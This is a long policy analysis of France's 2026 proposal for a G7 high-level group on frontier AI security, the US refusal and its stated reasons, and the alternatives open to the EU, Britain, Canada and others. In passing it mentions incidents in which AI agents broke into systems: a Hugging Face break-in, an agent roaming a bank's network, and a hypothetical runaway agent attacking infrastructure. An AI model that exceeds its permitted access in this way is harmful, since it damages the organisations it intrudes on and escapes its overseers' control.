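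A simpler alternative would be for the Cybersecurity Working Group to keep a list of contacts in the other channels and forward its warnings to them. That would probably work for an ordinary intrusion. It would work less well if governments had to decide together whether, for example, to advise companies to stop using a model, because a cybersecurity agency can't speak for the finance or foreign ministry. This is the best reason for making the proposed group high-level, though it applies to few incidents.

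### What Japan and the other members wanted

Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier AI models, and that the Hiroshima AI Process should respond quickly to new risks. He offered to cooperate with other G7 countries and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information. He also promised to promote the G7's values through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and to develop trustworthy AI with like-minded and developing countries. 春夏冬 doesn't report that he took a position on the high-level group.

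Japan had reason to like the emphasis on existing work. 春夏冬 argues that a new international institution would have started a contest over its design and leadership, whereas Japan could offer the Hiroshima AI Process as it stood. By August 2026 the process's Friends Group included 69 countries and the EU. Its reports are less useful in a crisis, because they describe how companies manage risk in general, and governments responding to a break-in need to know what happened that day.

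春夏冬 also points out that Japan would have to involve several ministries if the group were formed. Most members would have the same problem, because the four channels divide the subject within governments as well as between them. The United States had a possible solution in the Super Intelligence Force, which it had just set up. The force's leaders came from several departments and reported to the president, so one of them could easily have been the American member.

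Japan continued to discuss the subject with France directly. Officials from the two countries met in Tokyo on 5 November for their first regular dialogue on communications technology in almost two years, and AI security was one of four topics (日本時事新聞, *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論*, 2026).

Britain and Canada had made a more concrete arrangement a week before the October meeting. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that they would share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. It also renewed their two AI institutes' commitment to work together. The statement's passage on the high-level group mentions none of these tasks. Canada also still had a more ambitious idea of its own, a technology stability board.

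Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had gone further still in early September, when he responded to the incidents with AI agents by calling for international oversight modelled on nuclear supervision, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). The comparison suggests inspectors and binding rules, which the October text doesn't contain. These earlier positions don't show what the British, Canadian and German ministers said on 20 October, but none of them would have had an obvious reason to oppose a group that only coordinated. The United States also took part in the meeting, but the statement doesn't attribute any view to it.

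### What the text left open

The passage on the group doesn't specify who would belong to it. "High-level" could mean ministers, their deputies, the leaders' personal representatives or the heads of AI security institutes. A minister can commit a government but may not understand a test result, while an institute's director would understand the result but lack that authority. The role of the EU and the OECD, which both attended the meeting, is also unclear.

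The passage also doesn't give the group any powers. The group could presumably make recommendations, as other G7 groups do, but the text doesn't explain what would happen if a member ignored one. It doesn't define a "serious" development or specify who could call an urgent meeting. In a fast-moving incident, a government that wanted to protect a domestic company might deny that the development was serious.

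Officials can coordinate using only a written summary of a test, but they need the test records or the model to check that summary, and the proposal doesn't guarantee access to either. It also has no rules on secrecy. A useful warning might contain classified information, trade secrets or instructions that an attacker could copy. Governments would hesitate to send such a warning to the other G7 governments and the EU without knowing who would read it.

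The passage doesn't mention a budget or staff. A small group of officials could rely on their ministries' staff, but a group that examined models couldn't. Either would have needed a chair after December. The country that holds the G7 presidency usually chairs its working groups, as France did when it took over the cybersecurity group from Canada for 2026. On that pattern, the United States would have led the high-level group from 1 January 2027, ten weeks after the meeting. This made American support even more important than the consensus rule alone did, because a reluctant chair could decline to call meetings.

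On 4 November, Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the proposed group would assess the safety of the most advanced models. Assessing models is a much bigger job than easing coordination between G7 tracks, and would require testers, agreed thresholds and access to the models.

Le Hénanff may have been simplifying for the senators, or she may have meant that officials would discuss assessments their national institutes had already made. Either explanation would fit the October text fairly well. France may also have wanted a stronger group all along and softened the chair's statement to keep the United States in the discussion, in which case the published text shows only the least that France was asking for.

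## 4 November 2026: the US refusal and its stated reasons

On 4 November 2026, Anne Le Hénanff told French senators that the United States would not issue a common text on frontier AI models with the other six G7 governments. The United States had asked those governments to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official gave a different reason, saying that France had proposed a body with no clear responsibilities that would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official was right that the plan was vague, but a narrower mandate could have fixed that. The United States had also just agreed to discuss AI incidents with China, so it evidently had no general objection to international coordination on the subject.

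### The Senate hearing

Le Hénanff was answering questions from the Senate's economic affairs committee, and the hearing covered much more than the G7. *Sécurité, emploi* (2026), a summary by the Senate's television channel, Public Sénat, doesn't mention the G7. It reports that she defended a French "third way" in AI that would be sustainable, inclusive and sovereign, and would avoid dependence on American and Chinese models. She wanted public buyers to favour European suppliers. Senators also asked her about cyberattacks and the environmental footprint of data centres. *Souveraineté et emplois* (Molierac, 2026) likewise describes the hearing as a review of the government's whole AI strategy.

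France could consistently seek information about American models while trying not to depend on them, because criminals can use an American model to attack a French hospital even if the hospital buys French software. But the two aims were awkward to pursue together. Le Hénanff was asking Washington to share more about its companies' most valuable products while arguing that French public money should go to their European competitors. Two of her three adjectives, "sustainable" and "inclusive", were also the words the Trump administration had disliked in the 2025 Paris summit declaration.

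Le Hénanff told the senators that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to get the G7 countries to commit to the high-level group. The group would have assessed the safety of the most advanced models and exchanged information about risks and incidents. She said the effort failed because the United States chose to follow its own approach. Politico reported her remarks about the G7, and *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026) relayed Politico's article in the Greek newspaper *To Pontiki* the next day.

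She said that "at this stage" the Americans weren't willing to issue a common text with the other six. She added that France regretted this but would keep moving forward on the subject "as Europeans". She proposed resuming the G7 talks in December.

Her reference to "the other six" suggests that the rest of the G7 was ready to sign something, but doesn't prove it. The chair's October statement recorded support for the group only from France, and a minister explaining a failure has reason to present it as six against one.

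She didn't say when the Americans had refused, but it was probably at or before the October meeting. The Super Intelligence Force had met for the first time only five days before that meeting and had just begun a 120-day review of AI policy, so an American delegation could hardly have committed to a new international group that week. A refusal by then would also explain why France issued only a chair's statement afterwards.

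### The White House reply

The White House official, whom the Greek article doesn't name, said that France had proposed a body for cooperation on AI "without clearly defined responsibilities" and that the administration was concerned such a body would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official also pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, which was bringing government and industry together to speed up innovation and make the use of AI models safe.

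Both accounts of the refusal come from this one news report. Public Sénat confirms the date of the hearing and the committee, but not the remarks about the G7. Le Hénanff spoke on the record in front of senators and cameras, so anyone who misquoted her would risk a quick correction. The official's words are harder to check because the official is unnamed. The quotations were also translated from French or English into Greek and then into English, so their exact wording should not be relied on too heavily.

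### Delay or objection in principle

If the United States only wanted to finish its own assessment first, it might have joined the group later. But its other explanation, that the group was unnecessary bureaucracy, would still apply after the assessment.

Both explanations may be true. Le Hénanff was describing the American response to a common text, whereas the official was criticising the proposed body. A government can want more time before it signs anything about frontier AI models and also dislike the proposed group.

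Each speaker also had a reason to prefer their own version. Le Hénanff wanted to reopen the talks in December, so it suited her to describe the refusal as temporary. The White House official had reason to sound firm because President Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI six weeks earlier.

The request to wait is believable because the administration hadn't settled its own policy. In early September it was still debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, under the supervision of a federal agency. The administration was also working on a replacement for President Biden's "diffusion rule", which had sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced American chips and models.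 It therefore had good reason to put off international commitments on AI regulation and on allies' access to American technology.

Le Hénanff didn't specify which assessment the Americans meant. It may have been the report on AI risks that the Super Intelligence Force had requested from the president's science advisers, or the force's whole 120-day review. If it was the review, France's G7 presidency would end before the results were due, so the delay would have had almost the same effect on France as a refusal.

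### Whether the plan was ill-defined

The official's first complaint is accurate. The chair's October statement left the high-level group's membership and powers open, and Le Hénanff's remarks to the senators about assessing models went beyond it. An American official comparing the two could reasonably have worried that agreeing to regular meetings would lead to requests to inspect unreleased models.

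France could have prevented this with a few lines of text. When the G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, they asked it to review existing cooperation against money laundering and consider further measures. They set a deadline of April 1990 for its report and left France to call the first meeting. From that short mandate, every government knew what it was agreeing to and when it could judge the results.

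The best reply to the complaint is that vagueness is a reason to improve a draft. The United States was at the October meeting where the ministers discussed the idea, and it could have asked for a group that only passed on warnings about AI incidents, had no power to test or regulate, and would close after a year unless every member wanted to continue. Κουνέλη mentions no such counterproposal, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one, since governments usually keep their negotiating positions private. Still, according to Le Hénanff, the United States asked the others to wait, which wouldn't have made the mandate any clearer.

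The administration also accepted some vagueness in its own body when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force eleven days before it adopted a charter. The G7 could likewise have agreed on the idea of France's group first and settled its terms of reference afterwards. But the United States had more reason to insist on clear terms in advance for the G7 group, because changing that group's mandate would need everyone's agreement, while Trump can redirect or close his own task force whenever he likes.

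### Whether the group would have duplicated existing work

The complaint about bureaucracy was partly that other bodies already did the job. The G7 had four channels dealing with some aspect of AI security, and the AI security institutes had their own network for testing methods. Another group would have drawn on the same few experts. A country may have only a handful of people who understand both a model's test results and their consequences for national security, and preparing for a meeting in Paris would take them away from testing.

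France answered that the group would connect these channels instead of replacing them. This is convincing for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which concern several ministries at once, but less so for routine work, because cybersecurity agencies already exchange warnings about software flaws and wouldn't need a more senior group to do the same.

The White House could have strengthened its case by pointing out that the G7 already has people who work across all the tracks. Each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who prepares the summits and can reach any ministry. In an emergency, the seven sherpas and their EU counterpart could hold a call within hours. But they aren't AI specialists, and they also deal with wars, trade disputes and everything else leaders discuss. A sherpa new to AI incidents would first have to work out which officials and companies to contact,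 which a dedicated group could have done in advance.

A much lighter arrangement could have met both sides' concerns. In December 1997 the justice and interior ministers of the G7 countries and Russia agreed in Washington that each country would name a contact for computer crime who would be available at any hour. Police use this network to ask other countries to preserve digital evidence before someone deletes it. The network has since spread far beyond its original members without becoming a large organisation. A similar list for AI incidents would have needed little more than one trained person on call in each government.

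This precedent suggests that the French group's size wasn't the difficulty, since eight senior officials and their assistants would add almost nothing to the US government's workload. "Bureaucracy" makes more sense as a complaint about another place where American officials would have to explain American models to foreigners, or as a fear that a small group would grow. International bodies tend to acquire more tasks than their founders gave them; the Financial Action Task Force, for example, was supposed to write one report and still exists.

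### Whether a national task force could do the job

The official's third reason is partly right. If an American company's model misbehaves, the US government can reach the developer sooner than any foreign ministry could. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are also senior enough to decide on the American response quickly.

The announcement, as reported in Xinhua's *Trump annonce la création d'un nouveau groupe de travail fédéral* (2026), gives foreign governments no role in the task force. The table compares the task force with the group France proposed, as both stood in early November 2026.

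| | Super Intelligence Force | High-level group |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Already at work, with a charter | An option in a chair's statement |
| Members | Senior US officials | Senior officials from the G7 governments, with the exact membership undecided |
| Testing | No testers of its own, but other US agencies test models | None in the October text; Le Hénanff told senators it would assess models |
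| Incident reports | A planned system for companies to warn the US government | Governments would share information, with no duty on companies to report |
| Foreign participation | None announced | The other G7 members; the EU's role was unclear |

The force and the group would have handled different stages of the same problem, so the force couldn't replace the group unless the US also shared what it learned with its allies.

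Information would also have needed to go in the other direction. Suppose a German bank discovers that an AI agent has been moving through its network for a week. The German authorities have records of the attack but don't know which model is responsible, and the American company that runs it may not know about the attack. The authorities need a contact in Washington who can ask several companies at once. Without one, they would probably go through the cybersecurity agencies, which might work but would depend on personal contacts.

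Foreign governments also have expertise that the task force lacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, built the Zero Energy cyber range. Even a task force concerned only with American interests would want to know what the British testers found.

The official presented the force as a partnership with industry, but The Next Web reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had asked at the Évian summit for an international alliance on AI rules. The White House therefore can't easily argue that its work with AI companies makes an international group unnecessary.

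### Earlier American statements

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, had described the administration's position in more detail at an Atlantic Council event in early June. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. The aim would be to identify "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination". The administration was discussing this but hadn't decided what to do.

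By this standard, much of the French proposal should have been acceptable. A G7 group wouldn't be supranational, because the G7 decides by consensus and can't bind members that disagree, as the EU's institutions can in some areas. Exchanging information about AI incidents also fits Helberg's idea of real-world harms, since his first example was cyberattacks. France's plan to assess models before they have harmed anyone fits less well.

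His remarks also support Le Hénanff's account. In June the administration hadn't decided how far to coordinate with other governments, and in November it was asking them to wait. The two statements are consistent, though five months is a long time to leave the question open, especially after the summer's incidents.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports the official's version. It welcomed cooperation among like-minded countries but said too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or "vague 'codes of conduct'". It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. China isn't in the G7, so that last concern hardly applies, but the complaint about vagueness closely resembles what the official said about the French plan sixteen months later.

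Before a G20 gathering in early September, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press member countries not to set up new regulatory bodies, as Axios noted. The French group wouldn't have been a regulator. It would still have been embarrassing for the United States to join a new international AI body, particularly one that a French minister described as assessing models, two months after urging other countries not to create new ones.

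The United States was willing to attend modest international discussions of AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that the US sent an adviser from the White House's science office to a large international dialogue on AI that summer and took part only at "working level", meaning through officials, not ministers. France was asking for senior officials. A more junior group might have met less resistance, but it would also have been less able to settle disagreements between ministries.

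The administration was still willing to sign some G7 texts. On 9 and 10 November, less than a week after the hearing, its secretary of state met the other G7 foreign ministers in Paris, where they agreed on a joint declaration. In its passages on Ukraine, the ministers condemned attacks on civilian ships in the Black Sea and supported "US-led efforts" to negotiate peace (France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026)). The Americans could evidently agree on a difficult subject under France's presidency, at least when the wording recognised their leadership.

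### The AI dialogue with China

The United States was more open to AI talks with China, its main rival in the technology. Euronews' *Les États-Unis et la Chine veulent instaurer un "dialogue IA"* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries wanted a dialogue about their shared concerns. After a summit that month, Washington announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

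These plans coincided with some of Trump's strongest public statements against controlling AI. He wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump's public statements therefore did not reliably show what his government would accept.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice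 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

The incident channel with China has much the same purpose as the information sharing France wanted in the G7. If rival governments should warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, it is hard to argue that the same warnings among allies are needless bureaucracy.

A good counterargument is that rivals need such a channel more than allies do. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because of a similar danger. Nobody expects France to retaliate against the United States over a runaway AI agent, and allies can already use their ordinary diplomatic and intelligence contacts.

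This explains why the channel with China was more urgent, but not why a channel with allies would be useless. Allies have to stop an incident from spreading, since their banks, software and cloud services are closely connected. Intelligence contacts also vary among G7 members, with Britain and Canada exchanging secrets with Washington much more freely than Italy or Japan.

The more revealing difference is the form of the talks. With China, the United States deals with one government, can end the talks whenever it wants, and isn't bound by a text that several countries have negotiated. China also develops advanced models, so each side has something to disclose. In the G7, the United States would have supplied most of the information about models and faced questions from six governments and the EU. Together with Helberg's remarks, the dialogue with China suggests that the administration objected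 less to coordination than to standing multilateral groups whose agenda it didn't control.

### Possible unstated motives

The official gave none of the following motives. They are inferences from other American policies, and the evidence for each is mixed.

The United States may have wanted to keep control of who could use its best models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described frontier AI models, chips and infrastructure as "new instruments of American influence" and argued that the White House now judged allies by how much they could help it win the AI race. A group that assessed models would have needed regular access to them, which is harder to withdraw than access granted as a favour. The order against Anthropic in June had shown how quickly Washington could act when it had made no promises to its allies.

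But the administration didn't keep allied testers away from American models. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 November, six days after the Senate hearing. Withholding access also has a disadvantage for the United States, because allies could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, as The Jerusalem Post pointed out in its report on the trusted partners scheme. If controlling access was a motive, the administration probably wanted to decide case by case rather than shut everyone out.

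The United States may also have wanted to control AI standards. Arthur Mensch of Mistral had worried that whoever owned them would gain a lasting advantage, and the same reasoning could have made Washington reluctant to let a French-led group start writing them. The United States was about to take over the G7 presidency and could then propose a group on its own terms, which would fit the request to wait particularly well. But the official offered only a national task force and didn't suggest an American-led alternative within the G7.

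The US government may also have worried about what the EU would do with information shared with the group. The European Commission takes part in the G7, and under the AI Act it can evaluate general-purpose models and fine the companies that make them. An American official who told the group about a weakness in a new model might in effect be reporting an American company to a regulator. The administration already had a low opinion of European rules, and Helberg had said in Brussels in April that they were driving American companies away and leaving Europe behind technologically.

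This concern would be legitimate, and it is more specific than a complaint about bureaucracy. Financial supervisors in different countries often address this kind of concern by signing agreements that limit how each side may use the other's confidential information. The G7 could have adopted a similar rule barring members from using the group's warnings to punish a company. The French text contained no such rule, and the US did not request one in its reply, as Κουνέλη relayed it.

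## November and December 2026: what France and the others could still do

When Anne Le Hénanff told the Senate about the US refusal, France had eight weeks left in its G7 presidency. She wanted to reopen the talks in December and to keep moving forward "as Europeans" in the meantime. The talks could not reopen without American consent, but the EU already had legal powers over American models sold in Europe.

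### The December talks

Le Hénanff proposed only that the talks resume in December. Κουνέλη gives no date or format, and by 5 December there was no public sign of an invitation, a revised text or a meeting. Officials may have been talking in private, as they usually do before ministers meet.

The United States would probably have refused a second request for the same group in December. It had asked the others to wait for its own assessment, and the Super Intelligence Force's review was due to run until February.

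France could have asked for a short paper on which dangers each government tests for and what results it treats as serious. This request didn't depend on the review. The paper would have kept a promise that the United States and the other members made in May, to start discussing how to make their risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, without creating a new body. That promise covered only France's presidency, so it would expire on 31 December. The Americans couldn't have disclosed their classified cyber tests, but they could have described the general categories.

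### The American presidency in 2027

France holds the presidency until the end of the year, as Herrero noted in May. The United States is next in the rotation, as it was after France's 2019 presidency.

From 1 January the US government would decide which ministers met and what they discussed. The French proposal wouldn't formally lapse, because the G7 had never adopted it, but nobody would have to put it on an agenda. Britain, which has more experience of testing frontier AI models than most governments, takes over the presidency next, in 2028. That is a long wait, given that models took only seven months to get from an easier British cyber range to the hardest one.

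The Trump administration's year as G20 host suggests how it might run the G7. At an innovation summit in North Carolina in September, the administration urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach to AI regulation, according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, asked company leaders what foreign governments should and shouldn't do. Elon Musk replied that new things should be "default legal as opposed to default illegal".

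The last American presidency of the G7 provides a more hopeful precedent. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel of AI experts, which became the Global Partnership on AI. The first Trump administration was the only G7 government to stay out, partly because it feared the body would burden the industry and duplicate the OECD's work. It changed its mind in May 2020, while chairing the G7, and presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China's influence on AI. Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, made the case for joining.

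The same administration raised similar objections in 2026, so they may not be final either. But the partnership was easy to join because its experts wrote reports, its secretariat was at the OECD, and it never asked to see an unreleased model.

### The foreign ministers and Pax Silica

One of the four channels that France wanted to connect, the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, is part of the foreign ministers' track. But frontier AI doesn't appear to have been a main subject of the ministers' meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement following the G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Paris* (2026) is indexed under countries such as Ukraine, Sudan, Haiti and Venezuela, not under AI.

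The ministers did discuss computer security in connection with the war in Ukraine. In their joint declaration, they welcomed projects under the Tallinn Mechanism, which coordinates civilian cyber aid to Ukraine. Governments set up the mechanism outside the G7 in 2023, and Italy was chairing it in 2026. G7 members can therefore cooperate on a technical subject without a G7 body.

In the same week the United States was promoting its own grouping, Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains. It wanted to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact and hoped partners would endorse the plan in San Francisco on 15 November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the word "superintelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate.

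The White House had just complained that France's group had no clearly defined responsibilities, and European governments were now making much the same complaint about an American plan. Both complaints were reasonable, since a vague text is risky for whoever doesn't control how it develops. The dispute also weakens the idea that the administration dislikes international AI bodies in general, because it was trying to enlarge one that it led.

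### Canada's appeal for speed

On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that a global AI safety board needed to be set up very quickly. He and Mark Carney had proposed this technology stability board in September. When reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, he didn't answer directly, according to CityNews' *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

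An apparent attack on Canadian government systems days earlier helped Solomon's argument. It affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online export control system, though CityNews doesn't report that AI played any part. Solomon also announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study cyber defence, which is useful but far too little to build an international testing body.

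By December, after more than two months of promoting the idea, Canada still hadn't said publicly which countries it wanted on the board. The word "global" suggests more than the G7, and Solomon had approached both G7 and G20 governments in September. The choice matters because a board of democracies might persuade American companies to share sensitive results, while one that included China would cover more of the world's developers but make such sharing much harder.

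### What the EU can demand from developers

The EU already had legal powers under its 2024 AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others.

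Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models in this category have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's power to enforce these duties started on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then order the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

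A company that refuses access or gives false information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, promise to send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. They also promise a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed that chapter, but Meta did not sign the code. The EU therefore already receives some of the information that France wanted G7 governments to exchange.

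These powers have gaps. The Act doesn't require companies to get the Commission's approval before launching a model, so an official evaluation will usually come after release. It also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so the incident might have fallen outside the Act even though Hugging Face had a large office in Paris.

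### The blueprint for testing before release

The Commission was working on the first of these gaps. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said in September that the EU was preparing a "blueprint" for pre-deployment testing and for giving trusted partners access to models. She added that the EU was still discussing the subject "under G7", according to Axios.

She didn't explain whether the blueprint would bind companies or who would do the testing. A voluntary one would resemble the American reviews. Virkkunen herself thought the two sides often ended up with similar safeguards, although the American ones tended to come from state laws and court cases. A binding version would probably need new legislation, because the Act doesn't provide for a waiting period.

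Her remark also helps explain American caution about the French group. The Commission would have brought its own plans for pre-deployment testing to it. A group that began by exchanging information could have become one where Europeans asked Washington to accept those plans.

European testers have methods to offer. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp has worked with both the EU and the British government, says that EU researchers start with a specific threat, such as a biological weapon. They use historical data to estimate what an attacker could do without AI, then measure how much a model adds to that. This avoids the common mistake of treating a model as dangerous because it knows facts already in textbooks. The EU also wants several independent checks, rather than relying only on the developer's assessment.

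Staff are harder to secure than methods. Canal said that people on the British side had "several times" resigned during a project and moved to OpenAI. A government that can't keep people who know how to examine a model will get little use from a legal right to do so.

### Britain's voluntary access

The UK's AI Security Institute has the opposite problem, with skilled testers but no legal right to access a model. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, says the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. Stan (2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review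 before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

The request went beyond Britain to cover independent evaluators in general, according to Saillofest (2026) in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*.

There is a reasonable case for an American review first, because if a new model can find flaws in government networks, the government will want to patch them before more people can use the model. But the delay could easily have ended British pre-deployment testing in practice. The American review can last up to 30 days, and companies reportedly submit models that are almost ready to launch, so the British might have received a model only when everyone else did.

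The White House dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give the British early access (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). A month later, the British institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

Companies can also refuse for their own reasons. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted the September episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

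| | European Commission | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The AI Act, for models on the EU market | The developer's agreement |
| Usual timing | After release | Often before release |
| If a company refuses | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | No penalty |
| If Washington objects | The Act still applies, but the company can keep the model out of the EU | The company can withhold the model |

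The British institute and the Commission would work better together. British testers could help the Commission decide what to look for, and the Commission could demand answers that a company had refused to give the British. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which it has a confidentiality agreement. The institute isn't a regulator, so the two sides would have to check whether it qualified or route the exchange through a British body that did. Settling this would probably improve testing more than another joint statement would.

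### The six acting without the United States

Acting "as Europeans" would leave out Canada and Japan, and Britain has no part in the AI Act. To keep all six governments involved, France would need an arrangement outside both the EU and the formal G7. The six couldn't issue a G7 joint declaration, but they could still sign a text as six governments and name a contact in each capital for AI incidents.

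American developers could give access to their models voluntarily, mainly to the British institute. The Commission could demand access to those on the EU market, and anyone could test the public versions, though with the safeguards on. The six could test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, on their own computers without American help. A joint programme on open-weight models would be the easiest place to start, and it would cover an area that the American reviews reportedly leave out.

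The biggest loss would be early warning. American agencies can see a model before release, run classified tests on it and question the developer. According to The Straits Times, the Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. Those reports would go to Washington. The six would learn of many problems only when a company told them or someone was harmed. They would also have no direct way to make an American company stop an experiment on its own servers.

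They also could not count on companies to help instead. In July the administration began requiring government approval of the lists of partners that get early access to the most sensitive models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official described participation as "voluntary" and denied that the government approved releases. Either way, a company that wanted to help a French or Japanese institute would have good reason to ask the US government first.

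This gives the six different interests. Britain has the best access to unreleased American models and has just seen how quickly that access can be interrupted, so it has more to lose than Italy or Japan from joining a group that the White House dislikes. Canada shares intelligence with the United States and has a similar reason for caution. The governments that could contribute most to a group of six may therefore be less willing than the others to join it openly.

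The six have some influence as customers. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan together have an economy roughly as large as the American one. They could refuse to buy a frontier model for government use unless independent testers had examined it with the safeguards off. Companies would have a commercial reason to cooperate, and no government would need Washington's permission to set such a rule. The drawback is that a ministry or public hospital might have to defend its network with a weaker model while it waited. The June order showed how much the allies disliked being in that position, which they would now be choosing for themselves.

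### A wider coalition

A larger group would be harder for companies to ignore, and part of one already existed. In September, twenty countries, including Canada and Germany, had asked UN members to explore an international institution for AI. In November, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with other countries and the developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) also links France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain with the call.

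The name recalls the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of voluntary principles that President Macron launched in 2018 and that many governments and technology companies signed. The United States did not join until 2021, under President Biden. France had learned that it could start an initiative without the United States and let it join later, although that took three years and a change of president.

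The developers' support matters more for AI than it did for cyber principles, because they hold the models. But even if Anthropic and OpenAI signed a call, they would still decide which testers saw an unreleased model, and the White House could still ask them to wait. The companies would also hesitate to share a dangerous result with dozens of governments, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A wide coalition could reduce that risk by having a few institutes do the testing and send the other members only a summary.

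Its members would also want different things. Before the UN's dialogue on AI in the summer, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and access to the technology) first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition built on the UN's membership would probably spend much of its time on who gets to use AI, which is a legitimate concern but wouldn't help determine whether the next model can break into a bank's systems.

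The international network of AI security institutes is a better base for the technical work, and the United States already belongs to it through CAISI. But CAISI was in a weak position. Euronews' *Le centre américain de sécurité de l’IA CAISSI sans direction* (2026) reported that by 9 November it had no director and was being drawn closer to the White House. Closer supervision could make CAISI's scientists more careful about what they tell foreign colleagues, but it could also give their findings more weight in Washington. It was too early to know which effect would be stronger.

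Without the United States, a wide coalition could still agree on common thresholds, train testers and pressure companies. But it would lack the only government that can give orders to most of the leading developers, so its standards would depend on those developers' goodwill or on each member's own laws.

### A text the United States might accept

The remaining possibility is to ask Washington for much less. The administration had agreed to set up an incident channel with China, and a State Department official had said in June that "real-world harms" might be worth coordinating on. A G7 text limited to AI incidents would be consistent with both. Each government would name a contact, warn the others about serious incidents that could affect them, and protect the information it received.

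To make this acceptable, France would have to give up the assessment of the most advanced models, which Le Hénanff stressed in the Senate. The Commission would have to promise not to base a fine on a warning from the group. That would be a real concession, because EU officials would still know that the model was dangerous. A workable rule might let them open an investigation only if they obtained the evidence independently, for example through the incident reports the AI Act already requires.

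The text would also need wording that both sides could accept. US agencies now had to use the term "super intelligence", which European governments had just objected to in the Pax Silica plan. "Frontier models" would avoid the problem because it names the technology without using the word "intelligence".

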